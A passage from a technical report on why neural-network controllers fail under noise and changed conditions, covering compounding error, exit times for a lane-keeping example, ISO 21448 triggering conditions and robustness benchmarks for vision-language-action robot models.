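A diffusion policy produces an action by repeatedly refining random numbers, so its randomness can depend on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the possible benefit with a one-dimensional system that multiplies an offset x by either ρ or −ρ at each step, where ρ is above 1 and the learner doesn't know the sign. A policy that adds ρx or −ρx at random cancels the offset half the time and otherwise multiplies its size by 2ρ. After ten steps, fewer than one run in a thousand still has an offset, but in those runs the offset has grown more than a thousandfold.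 The safety benefit is doubtful because the policy replaces a common failure with a rare and severe one.

In their simulations, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and adding chunks helped further. Such gains may have a different cause in practice. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compares policies on 28 benchmarks and attributes the advantage of diffusion and related methods mainly to combining injected noise with supervised step-by-step computation.

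### How closely real tasks resemble the worst case

Chunking greatly improves many robot policies, which might suggest that exponential compounding is common. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested other explanations for the improvement. They compared chunking with delayed policies, which compute a new action at every step from an observation several steps old, and with a method that picks the delay at random at each step. The table gives success rates on simulated robot-arm tasks.

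| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Delayed policies match or beat chunking on Libero-90, so committing to a sequence of actions cannot be the main benefit of chunking there. One reason delayed policies do well is that human demonstrators pause, for instance before pulling a drawer, and a policy that sees only the present cannot tell how long it has waited. Another is that older observations come from earlier in the run, when the robot had drifted less. Lazzati and colleagues also argue that a network trained on many delays acts like a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel, which would explain the results on Tool Hang.

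Zhang and colleagues, however, found that carrying out longer chunks greatly improved success on Tool Hang even when the demonstrator was a deterministic network that saw the full state, so human pauses cannot explain that gain. Because the benefit of chunking has several causes, its size is a poor measure of compounding error. Lazzati and colleagues also note that if a robot moves almost exactly to each commanded position, the worst-case error grows quadratically with the horizon, not exponentially.

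In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured error growth directly on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Each test altered one action by about the policy's typical error, replayed the remaining actions and tracked the gap between the altered and original runs. A state counted as unstable if the fitted growth rate was statistically clear and implied that the gap would at least double over the test period, and as stable if it implied that the gap would shrink by at least half.

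Over 24 steps, 3% to 31% of states were unstable, depending on the task and the source of the states, and at most 5.5% were stable. Over the first eight steps, 40% to 85% were unstable. The gap typically grew quickly and then levelled off, whereas in the worst-case construction it keeps growing. But the damping that the theory of chunking assumes was also rare. Each test introduced only one error, and a real policy can err at every step, so the total gap could still be large.

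Letting the policy choose a new action at every step often stopped the gap from clearly growing but seldom made it shrink. In this test, only 3 to 88 states per task, out of hundreds or more, were clearly stable. Goyal attributes this to training on expert demonstrations without examples of recovery, and recommends adding disturbed states to the training data, along with the actions that correct them.

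## Why no single event has to trigger the failure

When a neural-network controller fails under noise or in changed conditions, there may be no single event that set off the failure, although investigators usually look for one after an accident. The table compares four ways the lane-keeping car could cross the line, for an investigator who has a complete recording of the car's positions, readings and movements.

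| Route | What happens to the car | What an investigator could point to |
|---|---|---|
| Broken component | The position sensor sticks at 0.3 m to the left, so the car moves 3 cm to the right at every step and crosses the line after two seconds | The moment when the reading froze |
| Attacker's chosen input | A false lane marking makes every reading 0.7 m too far to the left, so the car drifts over the line on the right | The marking and whoever painted it |
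| Planted trigger | Someone has tampered with the training so that a certain pattern makes the network steer wrongly | The pattern |
| Ordinary operation | Several ordinary reading errors happen to point the same way | No single reading, movement or part |

In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) classify attacks and planted triggers as intentional failures. The unintentional failures they list include changed environments, noisy or tilted images, and tests that did not match real conditions. In these cases, the system's output is "formally correct but completely unsafe".

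An attack can also consist of many small errors, so an investigator cannot tell it from bad luck by the number and size of the errors. In an attack, someone chose the errors, so the investigator can look for a person or a device.

### The likeliest path out of the lane

Many runs of errors could take the car from the lane centre to the line, and some are far more probable than others. The probability density of a run of independent Gaussian errors falls as the sum of their squares rises, so the most likely run that reaches the line is the one with the smallest sum of squares.

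The loop shrinks every offset by a tenth per step. An error made k steps before the last one therefore contributes 0.1 × 0.9ᵏ of its size to the final offset. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of squares is smallest when each error is proportional to this weight, so the errors have the sizes K, 0.9K, 0.81K and so on, counted back from the last. They must add up to the lane limit:

0.1·K·(1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.1·K/0.19 = 0.6 m,

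which gives K = 1.14 m. Jung (2012), in *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes*, uses the same argument for linear loops with any number of state variables. The table shows the resulting path for a car that leaves the lane on the right.

| Steps before the last | Error (to the left) | In standard deviations | Recorded reading | Movement to the right | Offset after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
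| 9 | 0.44 m | 0.9 | 0.23 m left | 2.3 cm | 0.23 m |
| 3 | 0.83 m | 1.7 | 0.44 m left | 4.4 cm | 0.44 m |
| 2 | 0.92 m | 1.8 | 0.49 m left | 4.9 cm | 0.49 m |
| 1 | 1.03 m | 2.1 | 0.54 m left | 5.4 cm | 0.54 m |
| 0 | 1.14 m | 2.3 | 0.60 m left | 6.0 cm | 0.60 m |

None of these errors would look faulty on its own. The sensor produces an error at least as large as the last of them about once in 44 readings, or every four to five seconds. The recorded readings look even more ordinary, because the car's true offset to the right partly cancels each error to the left. The largest reading and the largest movement are each 1.2 times their usual standard deviation.

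Without the last error, the car would have ended 0.49 m from the centre. Without the error nine steps earlier, it would have ended at 0.58 m. Removing any one error on this path would thus have kept the car in its lane. Each error is one "without which the failure would not have happened", but so are all the others, and none of them stands out. (Real exits scatter around this path. The car may overshoot the line by a centimetre or two, and then the older errors often make no difference.)

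A single error could also cause the failure, but with the vehicle at the lane centre, that error would have to exceed 6 m, or 12 standard deviations. Fewer than one reading in 10³² has an error that large.

When a run of errors takes the car out of the lane, the first half of that run is not unusual. The car is more than 0.3 m from the centre for about 320 steps in every hour, and it almost always returns. Only the outcome distinguishes this run from the many in which the car stays in the lane, so calling the whole run the triggering event only restates that the car left the lane.

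Changed conditions make failure more likely in the same way. If the car responds twice as strongly to steering, the most likely errors to take it out of the lane are only 2.2, 1.7, 1.4 and 1.1 standard deviations, counting back from the last. At 36,000 steps an hour, the car is then outside the lane for one step every five minutes, compared with about one step every 160 hours under nominal conditions. The stronger steering explains why exits are frequent, but not why the car left the lane at a particular moment, since the steering was just as strong during the thousands of safe steps before.

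### Exit times

The exit time is the time until a system first enters its unsafe set. The mean exit time for the lane-keeping car is roughly 220 hours, which is longer than 160 hours because steps outside the lane tend to come in clusters.

With Gaussian noise, the car is certain to leave the lane eventually. Suppose that from any position in the lane it has a probability of at least q of leaving within the next M steps. Gaussian errors have no maximum size, so q is above zero, even if small. The chance that the car stays in the lane for n such periods is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A stable loop therefore does not guarantee safety for ever, although the car can take an extremely long time to leave the lane.

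Jung proved how the wait depends on the noise. For a stable linear loop with small Gaussian noise, the mean exit time grows roughly as

e^(L²/2s²),

where L is the distance to the limit and s is the long-run standard deviation of the offset. The exponent is half the sum of squares along the likeliest path, or 13.7 for the lane-keeping car. Halving the noise quadruples the exponent, and the mean exit time rises from 220 hours to more than 10¹⁶ years. Doubling the noise cuts it to less than a minute.

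Most neural-network controllers are nonlinear, so their most likely errors do not follow such a simple pattern. *Exit times for some nonlinear autoregressive processes* (2019) studies nonlinear loops with one state variable and noise added at each step. It gives an upper bound on the growth of the mean exit time, again by finding the path with the smallest sum of squared disturbances.

Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, argue that neither "stable" nor "unstable" describes such systems well, and borrow the term "metastable" from physics for behaviour that lasts a long time but is certain to end. One of their models is a wheel with spokes but no rim that rolls downhill, a standard simplification of walking. When the slope under each spoke varied randomly around 8 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the wheel took an average of 643,600 steps before it stopped.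 The average barely depended on the starting speed, whose influence roughly halved with every step.

The risk of failure per step in a metastable system is almost constant. Imkeller, Pavlyukevich and Wetzel (2009) note in *First exit times for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps* that the exit time under small Gaussian noise follows an exponential distribution. A car that has kept its lane for a year is no more likely to leave it at the next step than one that started this morning, so an investigator will not find a gradual decline before the exit.

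Talele and Byl (2019), in *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion*, computed the same quantity for a neural network that controls a simulated two-legged walker. The walker did not fall without disturbances, although its gait never settled into an exact cycle. They then applied brief pushes of equal strength, forwards or backwards, at one of two moments in the gait. The walker fell after about 32 steps on average when pushed in 60% of gait cycles, and after about 117 when pushed in 20%. The pushes are identifiable events, unlike small reading errors, but the walker withstood most of them. Whether it fell depended on its state when the push came, and that state depended on earlier pushes.

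### When a single event does matter

An eventual exit is certain when the noise has no maximum size, but a small enough maximum can prevent it. The lane-keeping car cannot leave its lane if every error is smaller than 0.6 m, because each new offset is then below 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.6 m. Real sensors often do have a largest possible error, but to rule out an exit in this example, it would have to be below 0.6 m, which is only 1.2 standard deviations.

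An engineer also cannot impose this limit by clipping the readings to ±0.6 m. No reading on the most likely path is outside that range, so clipping would leave the path unchanged. The limit has to apply to the errors, which the controller cannot observe directly.

The calculation also depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Imkeller and colleagues studied systems disturbed by sudden jumps. Such a system typically leaves its safe region in one big jump if the probability of a jump falls only as a power of its size, and through several large jumps combined if the probability falls faster than exponentially. The lane-keeping car would be in the first situation if its sensor were off by 8 m once in a million readings. Such a reading would come about once every 28 hours and would usually throw the car out of its lane by itself. An investigator could find it in the recording.

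Some changes in conditions begin with a definite event, as when a car enters a tunnel or a garage installs new steering software. The failure may follow within seconds, or weeks later after many hours of safe driving under the new conditions.

A network's performance can also collapse once a condition passes a threshold. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated drone that had to fly around a tree.

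| Wind | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Most of the loss came between 4.5 and 9 m/s, and Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone should fly only in winds of up to 4.5 m/s. An investigator could sensibly report that a flight had crossed that limit. But more than half the runs succeeded even at 9 m/s, so the wind raised the risk of failure without determining the outcome of any one run.

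### Accidents in which no component failed

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the hazard analysis used on the XQ-58A, assumes that accidents can happen without a failed component. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) contrast it with older methods that describe an accident as a chain of events. In their example, moisture enters a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts under pressure. Engineers can break the chain at any link, for instance with a coating or a stronger tank.

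This approach assumes that each event depends only on its immediate neighbours in the chain, and that there are no feedback loops. The lane-keeping car violates both assumptions. Every error changes the starting position for all later movements, and the controller is part of a feedback loop.

Leveson and Thomas also describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this noise, but it was not in the software requirements. Although every component worked as designed, the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

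The lander example supports only part of the claim about neural-network controllers. No component of the lander failed, but one false signal at a known moment triggered the accident. The lane-keeping car has neither a broken component nor a triggering event, and the arithmetic of its control loop explains why, rather than the general theory of accidents.

Other work in the same tradition does give triggers a role. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, analyse how people can lose control of systems that contain AI. They write that safety controls often degrade over time until "some triggering event" exposes several weaknesses at once. Following Leveson, they warn against responding only to that event and leaving the weaknesses in place. On this view, even when an accident has a trigger, the trigger may be a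 poor explanation of it.

### What ISO 21448 means by a trigger

Road-vehicle standards divide hazards by their cause (ISO, 2022). The ISO 26262 series covers electrical and electronic faults, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in a specification or limits of technical capability that can lead to hazardous behaviour. ISO's examples of causes include poor robustness to variations in sensor input, and it considers these causes especially relevant to machine learning.

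The two kinds of analysis can give different results for the same part. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a perception module that needs no special measures under ISO 26262 but may still misidentify objects on the road and create a hazard, even though no hardware has failed.

ISO 21448 seems at first to contradict the claim that a failure needs no trigger. In its cause-and-effect model, a "triggering condition" activates the insufficiency. The standard defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for the system's hazardous reaction.

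ISO's definition of a triggering condition does not require an event, which ISO defines separately as an "occurrence at a point in time", such as a tree falling onto the road. A note to the definition also allows for several conditions that "gradually happen". The scene in which the vehicle operates can include weather, lighting and tyre pressure.

Researchers often use "triggering condition" to mean a standing condition. In a worked example in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), the triggering condition is the presence of a pedestrian in an area hidden by parked vehicles. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses whole layouts, such as a cluttered or narrow passage. However, FAME's *Triggering condition* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated driving, gives "initiating event" and "activating event" as synonyms.

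ISO 21448 is therefore compatible with the lane-keeping example, but its term "triggering condition" fits some failures better than others. Doubled steering or a misplaced camera clearly qualifies, because it is present in the dangerous drives and absent from the nominal ones. When a failure occurs under nominal conditions, the only candidates are ordinary driving, which is also present in every safe drive, and the run of errors itself.

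*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* defines a triggering condition by its outcome, counting a simulated scenario as one if the system violates a safety constraint at any time during the run. With a noisy controller, the same scenario could meet this definition in one run but not in the next.

### Alarms, investigations and tests

Fault alarms are designed to detect abnormal parts or signals, but a system may leave ordinary operation without either. An alarm that sounds whenever a reading is more than three standard deviations from zero would go off about 97 times an hour in normal driving, but it would not go off on the most likely path out of the lane.

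An alarm based on the car's actual position works better, but it needs a second, more accurate sensor. With a threshold of 0.4 m, it would give 0.3 seconds of warning on the most likely path, but it would also sound at about 18 steps in every hour of normal driving. A lower threshold gives more warning but also more false alarms.

The XQ-58A had a safeguard of this kind, which disabled the neural network if the aircraft exceeded limits on its speed or altitude. Bowers and Thomas found that testers could not easily change these limits, so they could test the safeguard only by taking the aircraft to its real limits. Bowers and Thomas recommended making the limits adjustable.

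Investigators need a recording of the run-up to the failure as well as its last moment. On the most likely path to failure, the last error contributes 19% of the final offset, the last four 57% and the last ten 88%. A log that stores only fault codes would be empty. Replaying the drive with fresh noise would not help much either, because the car would almost certainly stay in its lane, and investigators could easily dismiss the failure if they could not reproduce it.

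The remedy should reduce the rate of failures, not just prevent the final error in one of them. Even if an engineer could recognise and discard all readings with errors of that size, a longer run of smaller errors could still take the car out of the lane. Reducing the sensor noise by 10% cuts the time spent outside the lane by a factor of about 27, whichever run of errors would have caused it.

Tests based on ISO 21448 usually begin with a list of triggering conditions. According to *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025), engineers combine each condition with a driving situation to make a scenario, then set pass-fail criteria for the vehicle's response. This works well when a scenario produces the same response every time. A noisy controller may respond differently on each run, so one passed test is weak evidence, and it is more useful to measure the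 share of many runs that end in the unsafe set.

ISO 21448 allows for this, since an acceptance criterion can be a maximum number of incidents per hour and a test can be a long endurance run. But even a long run can miss a failure. The lane-keeping car leaves the lane every nine days or so on average, so it has a 63% chance of completing 100 hours without an exit. For rarer failures, engineers need methods that search for likely sequences of errors instead of waiting for them to occur.

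Pass criteria also need testing in each new condition. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) proposes a statistical test for detectors that find objects in laser scans. Engineers choose a detector's threshold on data from one condition and use it unchanged in another, and the test checks whether the detector still meets its performance target there. A controller's rate of unsafe behaviour needs the same check, and a pass-fail test of a few runs can easily miss a change in that rate. In the drone experiment, the 95% success rate at 4.5 m/s would correspond to one failure in 20 runs. Without wind, the drone completed every run but sometimes flew closer to the tree than the required 0.25 m, which the success rate did not record.

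## What noise and changed conditions do to current robot models

Measuring a failure rate takes many runs, so researchers usually use simulation to test vision-language-action models under noise and changed conditions. Many use LIBERO, a set of 40 household tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as putting a black bowl on a plate or two coffee pots on a stove. The model receives a written instruction and images from a fixed camera, and usually from a second camera on the arm's wrist. Many models also receive the arm's pose, the position and orientation of its hand. A program checks whether the objects reach the right place and counts each run as a success or a failure.

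A perturbation test measures how success changes with one condition:

1. Run the trained model on the unaltered tasks and record its success rate.
2. Change one condition, for example by tilting the camera 10 degrees, and keep everything else the same.
3. Run the model again without retraining it, and compare the two rates.
4. Repeat with smaller and larger changes. The results form a severity curve, which plots success against the size of the change.

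### Progress on LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models against seven kinds of change. Modest changes to the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting pose could cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. For example, the model π0 completed 94.2% of the original tasks, but 15.8% when the camera's viewpoint changed and 6.6% when the arm's starting pose changed. Image noise, such as blur, lowered the models' success rates by 10 to 70 percentage points.

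When the fixed camera moved, the model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of runs with a wrist camera, while a version without one succeeded in only 16.8%.

Some models had learned to repeat particular movements in familiar scenes. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction so that it named a different object in the same scene, the success rate dropped almost to zero, because the arm tended to carry out the original task.

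In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) measured this reliance on images directly. They instructed a model to move the arm in a given direction and changed or removed the image. The predicted movement went the right way in 98 of 100 cases with the matching image, 63 without an image, and 35 with an image from the opposite movement, which is below chance. A misleading image can therefore override a correct instruction.

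As a remedy, Lin and colleagues included training examples that pair instructions with movements but contain no images. A model pretrained on a mixture of these and ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 83.3% of real-robot trials, compared with 38.3% without pretraining. Part of this gain may come from pretraining of any kind. Lin and colleagues also report better robustness to visual changes.

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested six of them in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates in each group of models. The average also includes changes to the background and the layout of objects, in addition to these four changes.

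| Condition | Ten models, 2025 | Six models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered tasks | 76.5–97.6% | 96.5–98.1% |
| Camera viewpoint | 0.3–66.4% | 40.2–72.7% |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1–50.3% | 38.4–75.1% |
| Image noise | 12.2–79.4% | 67.2–90.2% |
| Lighting | 4.4–91.6% | 93.7–98.5% |
| Average of six changes | 14–71% | 71–85% |

The weakest of the six newer models roughly matches the best of the older ones on this average. Changes in lighting now cause few failures, but about four runs in ten still fail when the viewpoint or starting pose changes. Success on the unaltered tasks remains a poor guide to robustness. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored highest on those tasks but came fifth of six once conditions changed.

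Small differences between published scores mean little. π0.5, the successor to π0, had the best average in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, at 85.3%. *JevVLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, and its results give an average of 79.3% over the same six changes. When the arm's starting pose was changed, π0.5 scored 75.1% in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* and 65.0% in *JevVLA*. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because the score's standard deviation over three runs in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* was only 0.8 points. The cause may be a difference in software or settings.

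### Changes to the robot's hardware

Real robots also change physically, as when someone knocks a camera or remounts an arm. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated eleven such changes to the cameras, the arm, its controls and the table, each at five severity levels. They tested nine models in 881,500 runs, with 500 for each combination of model, change, severity and group of ten tasks.

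For the eight models that completed the full test, average success was 93.2% on the original hardware. It fell to 91.4% at the mildest level, which included a 2-degree twist of the camera and a 1 cm shift of the robot's base, then to 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9%. Only the mildest level kept success within 5% of its normal value. Cui and colleagues do not claim that these levels match the drift of real robots.

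The next table shows results at the middle level of severity. In the first result, for example, moving the camera 20 degrees around the workspace cut success by more than half.

| Change | Size at the middle level | Do the images change directly? | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 20° around the workspace, 20% closer or further | Yes | 44.8% |
| Camera orientation | 10° | Yes | 59.6% |
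| Position of robot's base | 5 cm and 10° | Yes | 69.2% |
| Direction of movements | 10° | No | 75.2% |
| Camera's field of view | 8° | Yes | 77.7% |
| Commands per second | 50 instead of 20 | No | 78.6% |
| Table height | 4 cm | Yes | 84.6% |
| Size of gripper pads | 15% | Only in close-ups | 84.6% |
| Mounting of wrist camera | 4° and 1 cm | Yes | 89.0% |
| Strength of movements | 20% | No | 90.8% |
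| Noise in reported arm pose | 1 cm and 2° | No | 93.1% |

A dynamics shift can do much more damage than the table suggests. When the arm received 5 commands per second instead of 20, average success fell to 15.3%. At the usual rate, the arm completes only about 17% of each commanded movement before the next command arrives, so models learn to command large movements. At the slower rate, the arm completes about 64% before the next command, so it overshoots. When Cui and colleagues replayed one sequence of eight commands, the hand travelled 4.8 cm at the usual rate and 17.4 cm at the slower one.

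OpenVLA-OFT regained most of this lost performance when it received images more often. The model normally carries out eight commands before it receives another image. At the slower rate, its success was about 10% of its usual level, but it rose to 80% when a new image came after every two commands. Action chunking can limit compounding error, but it is a disadvantage when the dynamics change, because the model cannot correct an overshoot until the next image.

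Delay was even more damaging. In a pilot test, Cui and colleagues made the arm carry out each command 0.4 seconds late, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97% to 1%. They left delay out of the final scores because, in these tasks, software outside the model can remove the problem by waiting for the arm to settle before requesting new commands.

### Faults the camera cannot see

Training on altered images, a form of domain randomisation, helps with the alterations it includes. OFT-Plus has the same design as OpenVLA-OFT but was trained further on the changes in LIBERO-Plus. In LIBERO-RIG, it succeeded in 78.7% of runs with a moved camera, averaged over the five levels, compared with 59.0% for OpenVLA-OFT. When a calibration error rotated the direction of every movement, OFT-Plus scored 66.3% and OpenVLA-OFT 67.3%. OFT-Plus was no better with a moved wrist camera either, because its training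 had altered only the fixed camera's view.

OFT-Plus was the more robust model when tested with the fixed camera, but not with a badly calibrated arm. An engineer who tested only the fixed camera would miss this difference.

The way a model commands the arm made a larger difference to the effect of calibration errors. Most of these models command relative movements, such as one centimetre forward. If an error rotates each movement by 10 degrees, the hand drifts to one side until the model corrects the drift using a later image. X-VLA commands an absolute pose for the hand to reach, so the rotation applies to the remaining distance. If the hand completed such a move, it would miss the target by about 17% of that distance. Each further move would leave about 17% of the previous miss, so the error would shrink step by step, like the offset of the lane-keeping car.

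X-VLA succeeded 96.8% of the time with rotated movements, compared with 97.6% without them, while the other models scored between 46% and 78%. But when the fixed camera moved, its success rate was among the lowest, at 29.5%. The models also differ in training data and in how many commands they carry out between images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of absolute commands.

### Gradual and sudden failure

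In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models against 22 changes to the images, instructions, arm readings, commands and surroundings. Each change had three levels of severity, and the study included 93,800 runs. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of the unaltered runs and in 40% to 63% of the altered ones. The curves of success against severity differ greatly in shape.

| Model and change | Unaltered | Mild | Medium | Strong |
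|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, late commands | 92.5% | 59.0% | 44.0% | 14.5% |
| π0.5, motion blur | 97.0% | 65.0% | 34.5% | 0.5% |
| TBD-VLA, motion blur | 95.5% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 64.5% |
| TBD-VLA, missing arm readings | 95.5% | 68.0% | 39.5% | 0.5% |
| UniVLA, images out of focus | 79.0% | 52.5% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, distracting text in the instruction | 92.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

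All seven models performed worse as the delay in their commands grew from one step to five. When performance declines gradually like this, a moderate loss in one test is a warning of larger losses under harsher conditions. UniVLA's success rate collapsed between the mild and medium levels of defocus, so a test at the mild level would give much less warning. OpenVLA-OFT failed at the mildest level of distracting text, so the test does not establish how little text is enough to make it fail.

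The shape of a curve also depends on how the levels are spaced. The medium defocus is more than three times as strong as the mild one, so a test with intermediate levels might show a steadier decline. A model's success at one level is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform at the next level up.

The fall from the unaltered runs to the mildest changes is harder to interpret. π0.5 scored 97% on the unaltered tasks but at most 76% under each of the 22 mild changes. Even light image compression lowered its score by 22 points. In LIBERO-RIG, by contrast, the mildest changes lowered the models' scores by less than two points on average. The 22 changes were very different but caused similar losses, which suggests a shared cause somewhere in the test set-up that Chen and colleagues do not identify. Comparisons between severity levels are therefore safer evidence than the total drop.

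### A conflict over pose noise

The two studies had different results for noise in the arm's reported pose. Cui and colleagues found it the least harmful of their 11 changes at the middle level, while Chen and colleagues found it the second most damaging of their 22, after blocked camera views. Both groups tested π0.5 and the same published version of OpenVLA-OFT.

| Study | Noise in reported pose | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
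|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-RIG | None | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| LIBERO-RIG | 5 cm and 8° | 94.7% | 96.8% |
| LIBERO-MOR | None | 92.5% | 97.0% |
| LIBERO-MOR | 1 cm and 5° | 52.0% | 68.5% |
| LIBERO-MOR | 3 cm and 10° | 24.0% | 48.0% |
| LIBERO-MOR | 5 cm and 15° | 11.5% | 31.0% |

The size of the noise is unlikely to explain the difference. The strongest noise in LIBERO-RIG is similar in size to the medium noise in LIBERO-MOR, but OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 94.7% of runs in LIBERO-RIG and 24% in LIBERO-MOR. The unexplained loss that affects all the LIBERO-MOR changes accounts for only part of this gap, because OpenVLA-OFT typically scored about 62% under mild changes, almost 40 points higher than under medium noise.

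The effect of noise depends on where it enters the system. In LIBERO-RIG, only the model received the noisy pose. The low-level controller, which turns the model's commands into joint movements, still used the true one. Most of the models made little use of the reported pose. Even the strongest noise changed OpenVLA-OFT's first command by only about 7% of its typical size, and it changed π0.5's by no more than that model's usual random variation. In terms of linear propagation, the network's sensitivity to the pose input was close to zero.

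This finding doesn't extend to every model. X-VLA uses the reported pose to set its targets, and the strongest noise reduced its success rate from 97.6% to 77.7%. Two other models, NORA and MolmoAct, never receive the pose, so their unchanged scores don't measure tolerance of noise.

Cui and colleagues then added the noise to the low-level controller's estimate of the pose, using OpenVLA-OFT on one group of tasks. The success rate was 89% with 1 cm of noise and 47% with 2 cm, compared with 96% when only the model received the 2 cm noise. A faulty joint sensor on a real robot would give wrong readings to both the model and the controller, so the main LIBERO-RIG test understates the harm from that fault.

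Chen and colleagues describe their pose noise as a change to the model's input, which should have had little effect on these two models. Their results look more like those for noise in the low-level controller. In another test, they replaced all of π0.5's arm readings with zeros, and it still succeeded in 70.5% of runs, compared with only 31% under the strongest pose noise. If the model can work without the readings, errors in them should not matter so much.

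One possible explanation, inferred from the results, is that the noise in LIBERO-MOR also reaches the low-level controller, the software that carries out the commands. Other differences may also contribute, since the largest angular errors were almost twice those in LIBERO-RIG and π0.5 carried out ten commands between images instead of five. Repeating the test while checking whether the controller still receives the true pose would show whether the noise reaches it.

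### Changes that begin mid-task

In the tests above, the altered conditions apply from the start of a run. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MAX*, studied changes that begin when the arm is already approaching an object. They ran each of 8,000 cases twice for each of fourteen models. The second run repeated the first run's actions up to a chosen moment, when they introduced one change, such as a camera movement, image noise or a new obstacle. Because the two runs had the same history until then, comparing their outcomes measures the effect of the change.

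Every model did worse, losing between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. π0.5 fell from 79.7% to 65.7%. The starting figure is well below 97% because the cases came from LIBERO-Plus and a similar benchmark, so many scenes were unfamiliar before the new change.

These changes can be identified, but they did not determine whether a model succeeded. MolmoAct2, the model with the highest success after the change, solved 6,427 cases without it. With the change, it solved 5,091 of those cases and 264 others that it had not solved before. Other models could be far more fragile. The onset of image noise reduced Fast-WAM's success rate from 43.4% to 0.3%.

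A separate experiment compared a camera that moved before the run with one that moved during it.

| Model | Original view | New view from the start | New view mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three models did better when the camera moved later in the task, probably because they had already made progress in the familiar view. But in 84 cases, a model succeeded when either view was kept throughout and failed only when the view changed partway. In 13 of these, the model received a new image before the arm carried out any further command, so outdated commands cannot explain the failure. Testing each condition separately can therefore miss failures that occur when one changes to the other.

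Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. Changing how often four of the models received new images affected their scores, but at every setting success remained at least 11 points lower with a mid-task change than without one. Cleaning up noisy images before they reached X-VLA worked better. In 300 cases where noise began mid-task, it raised success from 40.7% to 47.7%, compared with 66.7% without noise or cleaning. Cleaning made 33 failing runs succeed but caused 12 others to fail.

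### Task success and harm

These benchmarks measure task completion, not harm, so they count all failed runs the same even though some could be much more dangerous than others. With oversized gripper pads in LIBERO-RIG, the arm picked up a mug and dropped it on the way to a microwave, which could break something. That risk was absent in many of X-VLA's failures with a moved camera in LIBERO-MAX, where the hand never came within 18 cm of its target.

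A successful run can also be unsafe, since the arm may hit something on the way and still put the bowl on the plate. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang and colleagues warn against treating such benchmark scores as a safety certificate, because they leave out the severity of collisions, the presence of people and the limits of real hardware. To measure safety, a benchmark would need to define an unsafe set, such as states in which the arm presses on a person or moves too fast near one, and record every entry into it, even in runs that complete the task.

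## Measuring how far a controller's behaviour has shifted

Engineers can often detect a change before they have enough runs to measure a success rate. They record a controller in nominal and in new conditions and calculate how far the recordings differ. Let Q be the nominal distribution of some recorded quantity, such as the lane-keeping car's movement per step, and P its distribution in the new conditions. (For a small network with known input noise, engineers can also compute the distribution of actions from the weights.)

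### Four distances between distributions

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

with an integral instead of the sum for continuous quantities. Its unit is the nat. It responds most strongly to values that were rare under Q and have become common. Engineers need probabilities or densities to calculate it, and usually have to estimate them from recordings. The divergence is infinite if P allows a value that Q rules out, so a single histogram bin that was empty in the nominal recordings can ruin the estimate. The order of the distributions also matters. Doubling the noise in the lane-keeping example gives 0.81 nats, but swapping P and Q gives 0.32.

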